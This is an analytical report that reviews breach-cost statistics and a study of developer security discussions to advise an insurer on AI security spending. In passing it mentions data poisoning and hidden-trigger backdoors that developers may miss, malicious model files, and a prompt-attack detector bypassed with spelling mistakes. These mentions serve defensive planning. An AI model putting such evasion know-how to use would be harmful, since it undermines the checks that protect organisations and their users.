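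The 2026 figures weaken the link between keeping data in several environments and having costlier, longer breaches. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) puts the cost of a breach at $5.39 million for data in several environments, $5.38 million for public cloud and $4.56 million for on-premises data. The extra cost of several environments over public cloud has shrunk from $370,000 to $10,000, which is negligible in a sample like this. The law firm Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) reports that breaches of data in multiple locations lasted 256 days, against 247 for all breaches. That gap of 9 days is down from 35 a year earlier.

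On-premises breaches were still cheaper in both years. Organisations that use several environments may be larger or hold more valuable data, so the insurer wouldn't necessarily save money by moving its data back to its own building. The categories also fit multi-cloud systems badly. They separate types of environment, so a company that keeps data in two public clouds might count only as a public cloud user.

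### What the 97% refers to

Atos supports its case for a continuous process by stating that 97% of organisations lack proper AI access controls. The figure comes from the 2025 edition of IBM's Cost of a Data Breach Report, where it covers only the 13% of organisations that reported a breach involving their own AI models or applications. That is about 78 of 600 organisations, of which about 76 lacked proper controls. IBM makes this base clear in the headline of its press release (IBM, 2025).

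The finding is that almost none of a small group of breached organisations controlled access to AI. It leaves out the other 522 or so organisations, but Atos' version would mean that almost no organisation controls access. The finding doesn't show that access controls help prevent breaches unless one also knows how many of the other organisations lacked them.

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls, and that only 40% of all organisations in the study used access controls on AI models and data. If both figures measure the same thing, about 116 of the 126 organisations with an AI breach (92%) lacked controls, compared with about 245 of the other 476 (roughly half).

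This large difference fits the idea that access controls prevent AI breaches. But the two questions may have used different definitions, and people whose AI system has just suffered a breach are more likely to call its controls improper. Some of the organisations without an AI breach may also have had little AI to attack.

Several other percentages have a narrower base than they seem to:

| Finding | Base | Approximate number |
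|---|---|---|
| 97% lacked proper AI access controls (2025) | Organisations with an AI breach | 76 of 78 |
| 92% lacked proper AI access controls (2026) | Organisations with an AI breach | 116 of 126 |
| 40% used access controls on AI models and data (2026) | All organisations in the study | 241 of 602 |
| 68% had no finished AI governance policy (2026) | All organisations in the study | 409 of 602 |
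| 34% regularly audited for unapproved AI (2025) | Organisations with an AI governance policy | 75 of 222 |
| 30% of AI incidents came through the supply chain (2025) | Organisations with an AI incident | 23 of 78 |

The 68% combines the 35% that had no policy with the 33% that were still developing one, according to Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), an article on the full 2026 report. Baker Donelson wrongly attributes the 68% to organisations with an AI incident, the reverse of Atos' mistake. Security Management gives $6 million as the average cost of any breach, but this figure covers only attacks in which the attacker used AI.

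### AI incidents and supply-chain causes

The share of organisations reporting a breach of their AI models or applications rose from 13% in 2025 to 21% in 2026. The increase could reflect wider use of AI as much as weaker security. In 2025 these breaches cost $4.46 million on average, about as much as other breaches.

Compromised applications, plug-ins and programming interfaces were the most common cause of AI incidents in 2025, at 30%. IBM calls this category "supply chain", which is narrower than the term's usual meaning, and counts data poisoning separately at 15%. In 2026 the same kind of compromise accounted for 27% of AI incidents, the same share as cloud misconfigurations that affected AI workloads. Each of these percentages describes about 34 organisations.

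Emerging Europe also lists average costs by type of AI incident. The highest is $6.07 million for model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers, and the lowest is $4.37 million for compromised applications and plug-ins. Each average covers so few organisations that one expensive breach could change the order.

The study has more data on supply-chain attacks in general, most of which don't involve AI. Attackers got in through a compromised vendor or supplier in 15% of breaches in 2025. These breaches cost $4.91 million on average and took 267 days to identify and contain, the longest of any route. The security company Cycode reports 258 days for 2026, which tied for the longest. Attacks through a trusted supplier may be harder to notice, as the signed LiteLLM release of October was.

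### What developers of AI projects discuss

Company executives may never hear about a malicious model file that an engineer deleted. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* covers problems that developers encounter, using their posts on Hugging Face and GitHub. The researchers followed links from 687,653 active Hugging Face models to their code on GitHub and collected about 2.2 million posts from the two sites.

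Only about 1% of the posts contained an obvious security word such as "vulnerability". The researchers labelled 723 posts by hand and used them to train a small language model to recognise other posts about security. The model scored 0.89 out of 1 in a test on 100 other posts, but only 18 of those concerned security. It raised the number of security posts found to 312,868, or 14% of the collection.

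The researchers then read a random sample of posts. They discarded 116 (13.3%) that didn't concern security and sorted the problems and fixes in the remaining 753. One post could contain several of each.

| Where the problem was | Problems | Share of problems | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and software | 945 | 62% | 369 |
| External tools and services | 339 | 22% | 289 |
| Models | 164 | 11% | 33 |
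| Data | 77 | 5% | 6 |

Ordinary software problems therefore outnumbered model and data problems by about five to one. The largest group was 325 incompatibility problems, such as a program crashing because it doesn't recognise a file type. Many security teams would call these bugs rather than security problems. When they are excluded, model and data problems still make up only 20% of the rest.

Hugging Face is also overrepresented in the sample. It supplied almost half of the 753 posts but less than 3% of the security posts overall. Discussions there are attached to models, so model problems are probably even rarer in the whole collection than in the sample.

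But developers can only discuss problems they notice, and a poisoned dataset may never cause a crash or any other visible fault. The low count for data is therefore weak evidence that poisoning is rare, and the experiments with hidden triggers give good reason to expect that developers would miss it.

More worryingly, developers proposed only six fixes for data, such as removing names from medical texts before training, compared with 289 for external tools and services, which mostly involved updating, replacing or removing packages. A fix in one category sometimes solves a problem in another, so dividing fixes by problems doesn't give a success rate. Even so, developers seem to have few established remedies for faults in models and data, and often work around them by changing a prompt.

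Fewer than 0.1% of the security posts were linked to an entry in the public list of known vulnerabilities. Many of the others described faults too minor or too vague for that list, but some were early warnings. When attackers put cryptocurrency-mining malware in the Ultralytics AI library in 2024, developers questioned the package on GitHub and used the discussion to work out what had happened. A scanner that only reads published vulnerabilities would not follow such discussions, so the insurer could have someone follow them for its ten or so most important packages.

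### Where a programme should spend first

Both studies support spending first on the systems around the model. For the insurer, that means restricting who and what can use each AI system, checking cloud settings, locking package versions and refusing model files that can run code. The developer study contains 85 reports of such files. In another discussion, a developer warned that users of ComfyUI, a program for generating images, had exposed more than 1,000 copies to the internet by using a start-up option they didn't understand.

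These measures also cost less than searching weights for backdoors, and they protect against several kinds of attack. The insurer should spend on models and data next, mainly on controlling where they come from and limiting what a bad model could do, because there are few ways to repair either once compromised. A company that trains its own models on public web data would have reason to give data controls higher priority.

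### Whether monitoring pays for itself

In the 2026 study, organisations with extensive AI and automation in their security work had average breach costs of $4 million, against $5.93 million for those with none. They also resolved breaches in 215 days, compared with 280. IBM presents the difference as a saving. Emerging Europe points out that the study doesn't control for how mature a security programme is, and a well-run company might both buy these tools and contain breaches quickly for other reasons.

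In the 2025 edition, breaches that the organisation's own staff and tools detected cost $4.18 million, while those that the attacker announced cost $5.08 million. Early detection may explain part of the difference. But attackers often announce a breach to extort money, so the breaches they announced may have been more damaging from the start.

Owning monitoring tools evidently doesn't guarantee fast detection. Organisations in the 2025 study took an average of 181 days to identify a breach. By the earlier calculation, a yearly audit that found every harmful change would take an average of 183 days to find one. The match is a coincidence, and an audit would miss many breaches, but 181 days is a poor result for companies that probably had better security than most.

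IBM also estimated how each of 30 factors related to the cost of a breach in 2025. Organisations that carried out offensive security testing, which includes penetration tests, had breaches that cost about $184,000 less than average. For those with tools that monitor systems exposed to the internet, the difference was about $161,000. These figures are the closest the study has to a comparison of testing with monitoring, and they are no basis for preferring either. The estimates overlap heavily, so they cannot simply be added up. The differences for all 21 factors linked to lower costs total almost $3.8 million, which would leave a breach costing under $700,000.

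Neither of these studies compares continuous monitoring of AI workloads with periodic audits. A fair comparison would have to follow similar organisations over several years, include those that had no breach, and record what each spent. Randomly selecting which organisations start monitoring first would make the comparison stronger.

The IBM figures include what an organisation spends because of a breach, but not the yearly cost of the tools and staff meant to prevent one. The insurer can still use them to work out how effective a programme would have to be. Suppose a continuous programme costs $500,000 a year and a yearly audit $60,000, both invented figures. Emerging Europe gives an average of $6.29 million for a breach in financial services. To cover their costs, the programme would have to lower the yearly chance of such a breach by about eight percentage points, and the audit by about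 one.

If the insurer's chance of a breach were only 5% a year, even a perfect programme would cost more than it saved on these figures. At that rate, a programme that prevented no breaches but cut the cost of each by the full $1.93 million would save about $97,000 a year. The case for the programme is stronger if the insurer fears a breach much larger than those in the study, or if the law requires most of the work anyway.

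Staff time is easy to underestimate in such a budget. Analysing the 753 posts in the developer study took about 304 hours, or 24 minutes per post. If the insurer's analysts needed as long for each alert, 20 alerts a day would occupy one person full time. An analyst can close a familiar false alarm much faster, but may need days for a real attack. Developers in the study complained about scanners that flagged harmless model files, and about a detector of malicious prompts that attackers could bypass with spelling mistakes. The insurer could therefore pay for a tool and for staff to clear its false alarms, and still miss attacks the tool was meant to detect.
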